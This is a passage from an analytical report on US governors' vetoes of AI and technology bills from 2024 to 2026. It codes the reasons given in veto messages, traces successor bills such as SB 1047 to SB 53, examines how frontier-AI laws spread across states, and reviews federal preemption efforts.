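| Newsom, California (D) | Likely in 2028 | No | Vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, signed SB 53 in 2025 |
| Pritzker, Illinois (D) | Possible in 2028 | Yes | Backed an AI safety bill in 2026 |
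| Youngkin, Virginia (R) | Often mentioned as a prospect | Not for the next term | Vetoed HB 2094 in 2025 |
| Polis, Colorado (D) | Sometimes mentioned as a prospect | Not for the next term | Signed a broad AI law in 2024, vetoed vehicle and pricing bills in 2025 and 2026 |
| Hochul, New York (D) | None evident | Yes | Signed a rewritten RAISE Act in 2025, vetoed A3411 in 2026 |
| Lamont, Connecticut (D) | None evident | Yes | Threatened vetoes in 2024 and 2025, signed SB 5 in 2026 |
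| Scott, Vermont (R) | None evident | Yes | Vetoed H.121 in 2024, signed its children's section in 2025 |

All three governors without an evident national campaign vetoed a technology bill or threatened to. So a veto doesn't require national ambition, and a forecaster who knew only a governor's ambitions would do poorly on these cases. The table also includes only governors who faced prominent bills, so it omits those who quietly signed technology bills or never received any.

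Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont is the most useful comparison. He changed direction over the same two years as Newsom without a presidential campaign, though he had also won large concessions by then. If both governors had the same reasons, these were probably the technology, the public mood and federal inaction, and ambition may have affected only how prominently Newsom announced his change.

Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin's veto of HB 2094, an AI bill, fits the idea that the effect of ambition depends on the governor's party. The Republican president wanted to speed up AI development, so a Republican thinking of national office had nothing to gain by signing a Democratic legislature's AI bill. But Youngkin would very likely have vetoed the bill even without national ambitions, because he was a Republican and Democrats had narrowly passed it.

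Colorado's Polis fits less well. He vetoed limits on AI-set prices and wages in 2026, the year other Democrats with national profiles began competing to look strict. He may have judged that moderates and donors would reward the vetoes, or he may have had no campaign in mind. In 2024 he signed Colorado's broad law on AI discrimination but urged legislators to revise it. His vetoes are consistent with the pro-innovation views he gave as his reasons, and ambition doesn't help explain them.

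Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois is the clearest example of a possible candidate who wants credit for regulation. On the day of Newsom's order, he promoted an Illinois bill that would require companies to follow their own safety frameworks and a third party to report every year on whether they do. He used the occasion to mock Trump, as Curi reported. Supporting a bill is easier than signing one that donors oppose, so his support is better evidence of his message than of how he would use a veto.

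### Was Hochul waiting for the election?

Hochul campaigned for reelection on her data center moratorium, a popular restriction. On November 20, 2026, seventeen days after the election, she vetoed another popular restriction, the accuracy-warning bill.

That sequence fits an electoral motive, but New York's habit of leaving contentious bills until late in the year would produce the same sequence. Hochul also vetoed the health data privacy bill in December 2025, when she was not on the ballot, and in 2026 she was seeking reelection rather than national office. A better test would compare the technology bills she decided before and after November 3, 2026, with bills decided on the same dates in 2025.

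Scott vetoed Vermont's privacy bill in June 2024, a few months before he won another two-year term. He evidently did not think he had to wait until after the election. Few Vermonters may have cared about the right to sue over data, in which case he had little to fear.

### Ambition and the last term

Newsom, Youngkin and Polis are the three governors in the table who vetoed bills and may have had national plans, and none of them could run for another consecutive term. A governor in a last term doesn't need the state's voters for re-election, whether or not the governor wants to be president, so the comparison can't separate the effect of term limits from that of national ambition. Pritzker is the only possible presidential candidate in the group without a term limit, and he has no prominent technology veto to compare.

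Being in his last term can't explain the change in Newsom's position, however. His second and final term began in January 2023, before he vetoed the truck bills and SB 1047, signed SB 53, and issued the 2026 order. His expected presidential run drew closer in those years, but the bills changed too. SB 1047 was much stricter than SB 53, so a governor with fixed views could have vetoed the first and signed the second.

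New York is a closer comparison. Hochul agreed to sign the rewritten RAISE Act less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53. Newsom was a lame duck who was likely to run for president, while Hochul was about to seek reelection and had no evident plans beyond New York. Both rejected a ban on releasing risky models and accepted a law based mainly on transparency.

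## Do the reasons in a veto message predict what happens to the bill next?

Governor Newsom vetoed two California bills on harm from algorithms on October 13, 2025. In his message on AB 1064, which would have kept many companion chatbots from children, he promised to work with legislators on a replacement. In his message on SB 771, which covered social media algorithms that promote unlawful content, he recommended first finding out whether existing civil rights laws were enough. Less than eleven months later he signed SB 1119, a successor to AB 1064, meaning a later bill in the same state with the same aim. SB 771 has no known successor. If veto messages often differ in this way, legislators could use them to decide whether to try again.

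### What a veto message is for

Governors write veto messages first of all because the law requires them to give reasons for returning a bill. The California State Senate printed each of Newsom's 2025 messages above the formal question of whether the bill should become law despite his objections. The message is therefore the governor's side of an override debate, even though overrides almost never happen in California. It can be as short as one sentence, as when Newsom rejected a bill on local transport taxes because courts had already confirmed the power it described.

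A veto message can also show what the governor would sign, which legislators don't know in the bargaining model. Some messages identify a specific problem, as when Newsom returned a bill on utilities' political spending because two of its provisions contradicted each other, which legislators could easily fix. Others give only a general direction. In a message printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), he asked the legislator behind a bill on construction payroll records to return in 2026 with a less burdensome version.

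The third purpose is to avoid blame. In each of the eight AI vetoes covered earlier, the governor expressed support for the bill's aim or for sensible AI rules in general. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed with its author that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Because all eight messages include such support, it doesn't help predict which bills will succeed later.

Voters don't always blame the executive for a veto. In a survey experiment around President Obama's veto of the Keystone pipeline bill in February 2015, people who learned that Congress had provoked the veto were more likely to blame Congress for the bill's failure. So were people who knew more about politics. The experiment varied what people knew about Congress, not what the president wrote, and it took place under divided government. It suggests that what people know about a veto can affect whom they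 blame, but not that a governor whose party controls both chambers can escape blame by writing a good message.

### What scholars have made of veto messages

Scholars have long disagreed about how to interpret the earliest presidents' veto messages. McCarty (2002) writes in *Presidential Vetoes in the Early Republic* that many believe presidents before Andrew Jackson, who took office in 1829, felt entitled to veto a bill only if it was unconstitutional, encroached on executive power or was badly drafted. Thomas Jefferson, for example, advised George Washington to defer to Congress when the constitutional arguments were evenly balanced.

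Other scholars point to early messages that gave policy reasons. Washington vetoed a bill to shrink the army partly because he thought the frontier needed the soldiers. These scholars regard many of the constitutional objections in other early messages as "window dressing".

McCarty found the messages too mixed to settle the question. He noted that earlier researchers had relied entirely on veto messages and on politicians' often self-serving statements. He examined presidents' behavior instead. Presidents before 1829 vetoed fewer bills than later patterns would predict, but the House was no more likely then to pass bills the president opposed, so these presidents seem to have had about as much influence as their successors. McCarty attributed the later rise in vetoes to wider participation in presidential elections, not to a change in what presidents thought the Constitution allowed.

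An executive may therefore choose reasons that audiences at the time will accept, whatever the real motive. Comparing the reasons in governors' messages with what happened to the bills next can show whether those reasons are informative.

### A coding scheme

The scheme below sorts objections into seven frames, or kinds of reason, and one message can contain several. The Newsom quotations come from official records, and Youngkin's comes from the message published by the Governor of Virginia. The Colorado Sun's *Polis vetoes three progressive bills* (2026) quotes Polis's letter on HB 1210, the Colorado bill on AI-set prices and wages. Campbell quotes Hochul's message on New York's accuracy-warning bill.

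| Frame | The governor objects that the bill would | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Cover harmless activity | Polis, HB 1210: "capture any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount" |
| Wrong target | Miss the real danger or wrongdoer | Newsom, SB 1047: "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" |
| Innovation or jobs | Hold back an industry | Youngkin, HB 2094: "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off" |
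| Duplicates | Repeat existing rules | Newsom, SB 7: "partially covered by forthcoming California Privacy Protection Agency regulations" |
| Cost | Strain the state budget | Newsom, SB 274: "cost pressures, which are not accounted for in this year's budget" |
| Unconstitutional | Invite a legal challenge | Hochul, A3411: "may present constitutional and pragmatic challenges" |
| Premature | Come too soon | Newsom, SB 771: "this bill is premature" |

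A separate yes-or-no code records whether the governor invites a new bill. Newsom did so when he offered to "develop a bill next year" on chatbots. General support for the bill's aim doesn't count, nor does advice to wait.

| Vetoed AI bill | Frames | Invitation? | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Too broad, wrong target, innovation | Yes | Newsom signed SB 53 |
| California AB 1064 | Too broad, duplicates | Yes | Newsom signed SB 1119 |
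| California SB 7 | Too broad, wrong target, duplicates, premature | No | Newsom signed SB 947 |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Innovation, duplicates | No | No known successor |
| California SB 771 | Duplicates, premature | No | No known successor |
| California SB 11 | Wrong target | No | No known successor |
| Colorado HB 1210 | Too broad, duplicates | None quoted | Too recent |
| New York A3411 | Too broad, unconstitutional | None quoted | Too recent |

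Five of the eight vetoes mention overlap with other rules, counting Polis's complaint that HB 1210 was redundant. The codes for Colorado and New York are based on press quotations, so they may miss a lesser reason.

Some messages are hard to code. Newsom objected that SB 1047 was both too narrow, because it left out small models, and too broad, because it covered basic tasks. On SB 7, the bill on automated decisions at work, he wrote that legislation should address particular misuses of customer ratings, which describes an acceptable bill without quite asking for one. SB 11, the deepfake-warning bill, is the hardest to code. He objected that a warning might not stop wrongdoers, and "wrong target" is only the closest frame for that.

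Ideally, two people who didn't know the outcomes would code every message separately and compare results. Here, a single coder knew which bills came back, and may have read an invitation into a message because a signed bill followed.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

| Vetoed bill and successor | Dropped | Kept | Changed or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 to SB 53 | Shutdown ability, annual audits, ban on risky releases, new state board | Focus on the largest models, safety plans, incident reports, public computing cluster | Incident reports go to the emergency services office instead of the attorney general |
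| SB 7 to SB 947 | Probably some or all of the notices to workers | Ban on discipline or firing by a system alone | Limits on behavioral analysis |
| AB 1064 to SB 1119 | Ban on chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms | Lawsuits on behalf of a harmed child | Independent child-safety audits |

Newsom's main objections to SB 1047, that it regulated models by their size and ignored how they were used, also apply to SB 53. At most, legislators addressed his other complaint, that SB 1047 lacked a basis in evidence.

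Newsom himself influenced what happened after his veto. He set up a working group of experts, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block. The group's March 2025 report became the basis of SB 53.

Legislators made their largest concessions on matters the veto message barely discussed. The message refers to the duties on developers only as "certain safeguards and policies" and doesn't single out the shutdown requirement, the audits or the ban on releasing risky models. It mentions the new state board only in its summary of the bill. A bill that followed the message literally would have covered small models too and varied its duties by use. It would probably have been broader than SB 1047 and drawn more opponents.

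Newsom also called for "severe consequences for bad actors", but he signed SB 53 after legislators sharply reduced its penalties. In this case, his invitation to try again predicted the outcome, but his stated objections did not.

### From SB 7 to SB 947

The veto message on SB 7 was a better guide to what happened next. Newsom objected to the notice requirements. He also opposed a rule against using customer ratings as a system's main input, because ratings can help reward good workers. He was more sympathetic to the rule against letting a system alone discipline or fire anyone, and objected mainly that new privacy regulations partly covered the subject.

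SB 947 centers on that rule and, according to WilmerHale, extends it to behavioral analysis. The firm's description is brief, so the bill may still include some of the notices in a narrower form.

Newsom's veto message predicted what happened next better than the business lobby's reaction did. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him for the veto and offered to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach" (CalChamber 2025). A year later it also led the opposition to SB 947. Legislators had narrowed the bill enough for the governor but not for the Chamber, which had asked him to veto the first version.

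### From AB 1064 to SB 1119

Newsom's message on AB 1064 was the most explicit of the eight veto messages. He warned of a total ban, argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely, and named SB 243 as the framework for the next bill. SB 1119 followed that plan, and descriptions of it mention no ban on chatbots that might cause harm.

Legislators kept AB 1064's approach to lawsuits, which Newsom had not complained about. According to WilmerHale, SB 1119 lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent or guardian acting for that child, sue. The firm found that no other notable AI or privacy bill that session created such a right.

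The audits are harder to predict from his message, since he had not asked for them. Nine days after the veto, supporters of AB 1064 submitted the California Kids AI Safety Act to the attorney general as a ballot measure. Jenner & Block reported that the measure borrowed AB 1064's ban on dangerous chatbots and added independent safety audits, a ban on selling children's data and a ban on internet-connected devices in schools. The firm expected it to qualify for the November 2026 ballot unless supporters withdrew it after a compromise in the legislature.

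A ballot measure changes the governor's choice because a veto may no longer preserve current law. The governor on the earlier scale normally accepts bills up to 7, but if that governor expects voters to approve a measure at 8, signing a bill at 7.5 is better than vetoing it. This would explain why Newsom accepted audits in 2026, but so would the growing public alarm about AI that year, or OpenAI and Anthropic's support for independent audits in two other bills. The sequence of events isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

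### Counting the outcomes

The tables so far list nineteen vetoed technology safety bills. Governors later signed successors to five of them, though Vermont's covers only part of the original bill, and vetoed successors to two. Seven have no known successor. Governors vetoed the other five in 2026, and legislators have not had time to respond.

The next table compares frames with outcomes. It leaves out three uncoded bills: one on minors' data, one on health data, and Colorado's 2025 bill on driverless trucks. A bill appears once for each of its frames, so the rows add up to more than sixteen. The drunk-driving bill fits none of the frames because Newsom mainly objected to undefined terms.

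| Frame | Vetoed bills | Successor signed | Successor vetoed | No known successor | Too recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong target | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Innovation or jobs | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicates | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cost | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unconstitutional | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Premature | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Bills vetoed as "too broad" were the most likely to have a successor signed into law. Before 2026, three veto messages gave this reason, and Newsom signed a successor to each bill. Only two of the other eight vetoed bills had a signed successor. If the five signed successors had been distributed at random among the eleven bills, all three "too broad" bills would have had one about 6 percent of the time. But three cases are very few, all three come from one governor, and the result depends on classifying SB 1047 as too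 broad.

An invitation to send another bill predicts a later signature equally well. Newsom invited another bill after vetoing SB 1047 and AB 1064, and Governor Scott of Vermont recommended a model for a new privacy bill. In all three cases, the governor signed a later bill. Newsom also signed successors to SB 7 and to the phone opt-out bill, AB 3048, without having invited either. Counting one doubtful sentence in the SB 7 veto message as an invitation would lower the chance of such a pattern arising at random from 6 percent to 1.5 percent, so these percentages deserve little weight.

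Only the veto messages for SB 1047 and AB 1064 called the bill "too broad" and also invited further legislation, and in both cases a later bill was signed. The combination is a promising predictor, but two cases can't show whether it matters more than either part alone, or whether the signatures reflect Newsom's move toward stricter AI rules between 2024 and 2026.

The evidence does not suggest that an innovation objection makes another veto more likely. None of the three older bills vetoed with that objection had a successor vetoed, and Newsom signed one of the successors. The vehicle bills don't clearly support the prediction either. When Newsom vetoed the first truck bill, he mainly argued that the state already had enough authority. Polis made his remark about the cutting edge of innovation in his second truck veto, so it can't have predicted that veto. The second bill still required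 a human in the vehicle, according to the Miami Herald (2026), which is a simpler explanation for the repeat veto.

Of the common reasons for a veto, duplication of existing rules has the lowest rate of signed successors, at two of six older bills. This makes sense in bargaining terms, because a governor who calls a bill too broad accepts that some rule is needed, while one who thinks existing rules suffice is content with current law.

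Legislators' choices affect all these results, because they decide which bills to bring back and may not bother when a message gives no sign that the governor would accept a revised bill. Newsom objected only to SB 11's required warning, not to its provisions on impersonation or AI-made evidence. Legislators could have dropped the warning and passed the rest, but no such bill is known to have reached him. Virginia's HB 2094 is also harder to judge because Youngkin left office in January 2026, so any version passed since then would go to a different governor. WilmerHale lists Virginia among the states with a system of independent AI audits, but that system has a different aim from HB 2094, which was meant to prevent discrimination.

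### Are the reasons only justifications?

Governors publish their reasons after deciding on a veto, and lawyers and political staff help choose them, so the reasons might reveal little about why the governor vetoed the bill. The best evidence for this objection is SB 1047, since Newsom later signed a successor, SB 53, that kept the feature he had criticized most. In a line-by-line reply to the veto message, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi argued that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it, which is close to a description of SB 53.

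Newsom's signing messages also weaken the idea that a named flaw causes a veto. When he signed AB 1043, which makes devices ask for a user's age, he noted that streaming services and video game developers thought its framework didn't fit their products, and he asked legislators to address their concerns before the law took effect. He also requested technical fixes when he signed AB 853, an AI transparency law. Hochul's objection about artistic content resembles the game developers' complaint, but she treated the poor fit as grounds for a veto, while Newsom treated it as something to fix later.

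Governors also repeat arguments that opponents have already sent them.

- The American Fintech Council's *AFC Request to Veto Artificial Intelligence Warning Legislation* (2026) objected to a "one-size-fits-all" notice three months before Hochul used the same phrase.
- A state senator, Choi (2025), in *Veto Request*, complained that SB 7 regulated even low-risk systems, and Newsom soon criticized its effect on "even the most innocuous tools".
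- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), whose argument about existing laws Youngkin shared, also raised the effect on smaller businesses, as he did in his message.
- In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026), it called the Colorado bill overbroad and warned that it would catch ordinary pricing tools, much as Polis did in his letter.

As in Virginia, the overlap doesn't prove that the letters influenced the governors. Phrases such as "one-size-fits-all" are common, and two readers of a broad bill can reach the same criticism independently. But the letters show that the governors had these arguments before the veto and did not invent them after deciding.

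Whether a governor's stated reason is sincere may not matter for prediction. Once a governor has publicly named a defect, it is awkward to veto a later bill that fixes it, and legislators can say they did what the governor asked. Newsom had promised a chatbot bill in writing, so vetoing SB 1119 would have been harder to defend than vetoing AB 1064 was.

Newsom's reasons also stayed fairly stable. In 2025 he vetoed two bills, on heat injuries among farmworkers and on nursing degrees, that he called nearly identical to ones he had rejected in 2024, and he repeated his earlier arguments. He also vetoed a bill to fund a study of women veterans' mental health, after telling its author the year before to seek the money through the budget. All three vetoes fit the view that a legislature gains little by sending back the same text. But a record of vetoes includes only the repeats that failed, so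 a full test would also need bills that became law despite largely ignoring a governor's objection, as SB 53 did.

A veto message also becomes less useful for predicting what happens to a bill when the governor leaves office. Polis wrote that exemptions for discounts would not solve the problem with HB 1210. He also took "little comfort" in having the state define which discounts are acceptable (Colorado Politics, 2026). A sponsor seeking his signature would have needed a different approach. But the bill's chances now depend on the next governor, since Representative Javier Mabrey, one of its sponsors, said it would be back next session and asked the Democrats running for governor whether they would sign it (Common Dreams, 2026).

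## Does a veto stop an idea from spreading to other states?

In June 2025, nine months after Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, New York's legislature passed a very similar bill, the RAISE Act. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, the same threshold as SB 1047, and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No state had such a law at the time, so SB 1047 was the closest precedent for New York's legislators.

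Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to others diffusion. Whether a veto stops diffusion depends partly on why states copy each other.

### Why states copy each other

Legislators may wait to see another state's results, such as whether a privacy law raises costs. A veto prevents the bill from producing any results to learn from. States also compete for companies and jobs, so legislators are wary of imposing a burden that rival states have refused. Governor Lamont's adviser reasoned this way about Connecticut's SB 2.

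A legislator who admires California's lawmakers can imitate them by copying a bill's text, whether or not the governor signed it. Outside pressure can work for or against a bill. Congress can threaten to withhold money, and advocacy groups or companies can promote the same proposal in several states. A veto should therefore slow a bill's spread most where states are learning from or competing with each other, and least where they are imitating.

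### How researchers detect diffusion

The usual method for studying how policies spread is event-history analysis, which Berry and Berry introduced to the field in 1990 with a study of state lotteries. Each observation is one state in one year, and a state leaves the data once it adopts the policy. The model estimates the chance that a state without the policy adopts it that year. Suppose 40 states lack a law, and 15 of them border a state that has one. If three of those 15 adopt the law that year and only one of the other 25 does, the rates are 20 percent and 4 percent, which suggests that neighbors influence adoption. A real model includes many state characteristics at once, such as wealth and ideology.

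Studies of policy diffusion usually follow a single policy. Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, looked for general patterns in 170 policies that began in the states, 81 of which later became national. Their model used 40 characteristics of the policies and their earliest adopters to predict which ones would become national. It was right 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.3 percent for guessing that none would. On average, about 25 states had adopted each of the 81 policies before it became national, but the number ranged almost evenly from one to nearly fifty.

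These results are a reason not to read much into which states go first. Connor and Clauset found that early adoption by states conventionally considered the most innovative was almost no help in predicting whether a policy became national. They did not test whether it predicts adoption by other states. One conventional list of the most innovative states is California, New York, Texas, Massachusetts and Illinois, and four of those five appear in the history of frontier AI bills below.

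Another method compares bill texts. *The Legislative Influence Detector* (Burgess et al., 2016) used an algorithm that finds matching passages, and reported 45,405 cases of one state bill reusing another's text and 14,137 of a bill reusing model legislation. Bills are public whether or not they pass, so this method can also trace text from vetoed bills. It can't show why a legislator copied a passage, and it misses ideas that a legislator has reworded.

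Most diffusion datasets record only the year in which each state enacted a policy, so a state whose governor vetoed a bill looks the same as a state where nobody proposed one. The definition Connor and Clauset use has the same gap, since it refers to policies that other governments have already implemented. They also left out alcohol prohibition because states reversed it, and Colorado's AI law would probably have posed the same problem. No published study appears to follow vetoed bills from state to state, so the evidence on technology bills consists of a handful of cases.

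### Frontier models: a vetoed bill that spread in a weaker form

| Bill | Latest step | Outside checks on developers | Shares features with |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed, Sept. 2024 | Annual audit | – |
| California SB 53 | Newsom signed, Sept. 2025 | None required | SB 1047, without its strictest duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Hochul signed, Dec. 2025; amended March 2026 | None required | SB 1047 at first, then SB 53 |
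| Illinois SB 315 | Pritzker signed, July 2026 | Annual audit from 2028 | California and New York laws |
| Massachusetts Senate provisions | In negotiation with the House, Sept. 2026 | Annual audit and frequent outside evaluations | SB 53's definitions, Illinois's audit |

When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she objected in a memorandum that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

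The amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed much of what it shared with SB 1047 and substituted provisions that California had enacted in SB 53. The original act covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. The final version uses California's two tiers instead (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Any developer of a model above the 10^26 threshold has some duties, and those with more than $500 million in revenue have additional ones. New York kept some rules of its own, which let its Department of Financial Services write regulations under the law and require developers to disclose who owns them.

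Illinois started from the compromise the other two states had reached. Its legislature passed SB 315 by 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, MeriTalk reported, and Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement are nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

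The main addition in the Illinois law is an annual independent audit, which advocates had failed to keep in the California and New York laws. SB 1047 would also have required one, so a requirement in a bill that Newsom vetoed became law in another state 21 months later. The Illinois audits won't start until 2028, and they will check compliance with much milder duties than those in SB 1047.

Senator Barry Finegold introduced a frontier-model bill in Massachusetts early in the 2025–2026 session. In October 2025, weeks after Newsom signed California's SB 53, a committee replaced his bill with a redraft, *Senate No. 2630*. The redraft defines a "critical safety incident" in four parts that match California's law almost word for word. One part covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, which two drafters would be unlikely to describe identically by chance.

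In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate put frontier-model rules into a $575.4 million economic development bill and then made them much stricter. The amendment, published as *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require large developers to update a public risk report every 180 days. The report would have to cover models a company uses only internally if they are materially more capable than anything it has released.

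The amendment would also require an annual audit and a separate outside evaluation at least every 120 days. Evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models and would have to assess how far those models can automate AI research. The developer could pay evaluators market rates but could not make payment depend on their findings.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported in September that Anthropic supported provisions of the bill that OpenAI and Google opposed. OpenAI's policy executives urged legislators to require annual audits like those in Illinois instead. Opponents of a bill can thus recommend a milder law from another state as an alternative.

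A committee of both chambers was still negotiating the bill then, and new legislative rules let it finish after the usual July 31 deadline (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). If the AI rules survive, Governor Maura Healey will receive them in a package based on legislation she filed herself, so she could not veto the whole bill without losing her own proposals.

Imitation and pressure from companies that prefer matching rules probably explain the spread of the frontier laws better than evidence that the laws worked. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, only about five months before Illinois legislators passed their bill. OpenAI endorsed the three-state approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", as a route to a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws already amount to such a standard, because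 developers offer the same models nationwide.

Newsom's veto seems to have affected the content of state AI safety laws more than the number of states that passed one. It led to SB 53, which became the model for Hochul's amendments and the Illinois law. If he had signed SB 1047, Hochul might still have demanded changes, but she would not have had a milder California law to base them on.

### High-risk AI: an enacted law that didn't spread

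By October 2025, California had a frontier AI law and no state had followed Colorado in enacting a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, according to MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation* (2025). At the end of 2024, most observers would have predicted the opposite, because SB 1047, California's earlier frontier AI bill, had been vetoed, while bills like Colorado's were pending in other states.

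Colorado's law, SB 24-205, applied to "high-risk" AI systems, which help make major decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It would have required developers of these systems and organizations using them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Polis signed it in May 2024 while asking legislators to revise it. In 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026.

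On May 14, 2026, before the original duties had taken effect, Polis signed a replacement law based on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Governors stopped two of the other attempts. Lamont's veto threats stopped Connecticut's SB 2 in 2024 and 2025, and Glenn Youngkin vetoed Virginia's HB 2094 in March 2025. HB 2094 was milder than Colorado's law, so weakening a bill does not guarantee that another governor will sign it. A Maryland senator introduced a bill resembling Colorado's in 2025, but it did not become law that year.

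Colorado's law, the only one enacted, might have encouraged other states if it had produced results, but it never did. Legislators elsewhere could learn only about its politics, which were discouraging. The governor who signed it kept asking for changes, and in September 2025 he made the competition argument himself, telling industry leaders that he wanted to "position Colorado as the best state to innovate in AI".

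The order of events also complicates the claim that Colorado's law failed to spread. Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 in April 2024, before Polis signed Colorado's bill, so the two legislatures were working in parallel. A dataset of enacted laws would show Colorado as the only adopter and miss the related bills passed by Virginia's whole legislature and Connecticut's Senate.

A milder version of the idea did spread. In September 2025 California's privacy agency issued rules for automated decisions on lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. Businesses that use such technology must notify people and let them opt out. The agency acted under an existing law, so the rules didn't need a governor's signature. Connecticut's SB 5 and Colorado's replacement law also rely on notices.

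### Independent verification: an idea with no known veto

Some states have set up programs in which state-recognized private organizations check AI systems against a standard. According to WilmerHale, California became the third state with such a program in September 2026, after Connecticut and Virginia. No governor is known to have vetoed such a bill.

Connecticut and Virginia approved verification even though their governors had blocked broad rules on AI discrimination. This suggests that the obstacle was the earlier bills' duties and breadth, not a general objection to AI laws. Verification requires less of companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed California's bills.

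The idea of independent verification organizations has also reached Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included them in a draft federal law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In Massachusetts, the Senate amendment would direct the attorney general to publish qualifications for outside evaluators and study whether to license them.

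Verification and frontier safety bills have each become law in three states, although only frontier safety began with a prominent veto. The equal counts are weak evidence because so few states are involved, but they don't support the idea that one veto lastingly hinders a policy's spread.

### Do privacy and truck bills fit?

Privacy laws fit the pattern in which the weaker form spreads, since comprehensive privacy laws spread without a general right to sue. Vetoes had little to do with this, however, because few governors had to decide on that provision.

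A veto can also come too late to stop an idea from spreading. Six other states had already restricted the sale of sensitive data when Newsom vetoed California's ban, AB 1542.

The requirement that trucks have a human driver spread from California's legislature to Colorado's, although Newsom and Polis vetoed all four bills that contained it. National unions may have mattered more than California's example, since they supported the same rule wherever they had allies. A dataset of enacted laws would not include any of these bills.

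A veto seems to have done the least to slow chatbot rules for children. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, but by the following June a growing number of states, led by both parties, had restricted how chatbots interact with people, especially children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The article, by the Associated Press, describes a general pattern of legislators returning with more targeted bills after a veto.

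### Federal pressure on state AI laws

As of December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws in general. The table lists the main attempts at such preemption and draws on Broadband Breakfast, PYMNTS and the sources discussed below it.

| Date | Federal step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Congress rejected it |
| Late 2025 | Preemption language for a defense bill | Failed |
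| Dec. 11, 2025 | President Trump's Executive Order 14365 | No statute behind it |
| March 20, 2026 | White House legislative framework | A recommendation to Congress |
| July 1, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Still a proposal |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act in the House | In committee, with a rewrite under way |
| Sept. 2026 | Senate draft | No bill passed |

In the executive order, Trump told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband program. The White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. EPIC argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

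Accounts differ on whether the administration has sued over state AI laws. The Associated Press found no sign in mid-June that the White House had done so. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had both sued over Colorado's law, and that the state rewrote it before any court ruled.

The Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Implied preemption means that a federal rule displaces a state law even though Congress never said so. The vote came seven weeks after Polis signed the replacement, so it can't have caused the change.

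Congress has been moving toward narrower preemption. The June draft, which would have restricted state AI laws for three years, drew strong criticism from members of both parties. Obernolte and Trahan's later FRONTIER Act would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would not affect general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors or the state's own purchasing.

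Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In November, with Democrats about to take control of the House, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stand.

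### How federal pressure confuses the comparison

Federal pressure makes a veto's effect hard to measure because the executive order reached every state at once. An event-history model compares states within the same year, so it can't separate the order from anything else that changed nationwide in 2026, such as growing alarm about AI. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after Trump signed the order. Her insistence on California's wording might reflect her own views, industry lobbying or a wish to make the law harder to attack as one more conflicting state rule.

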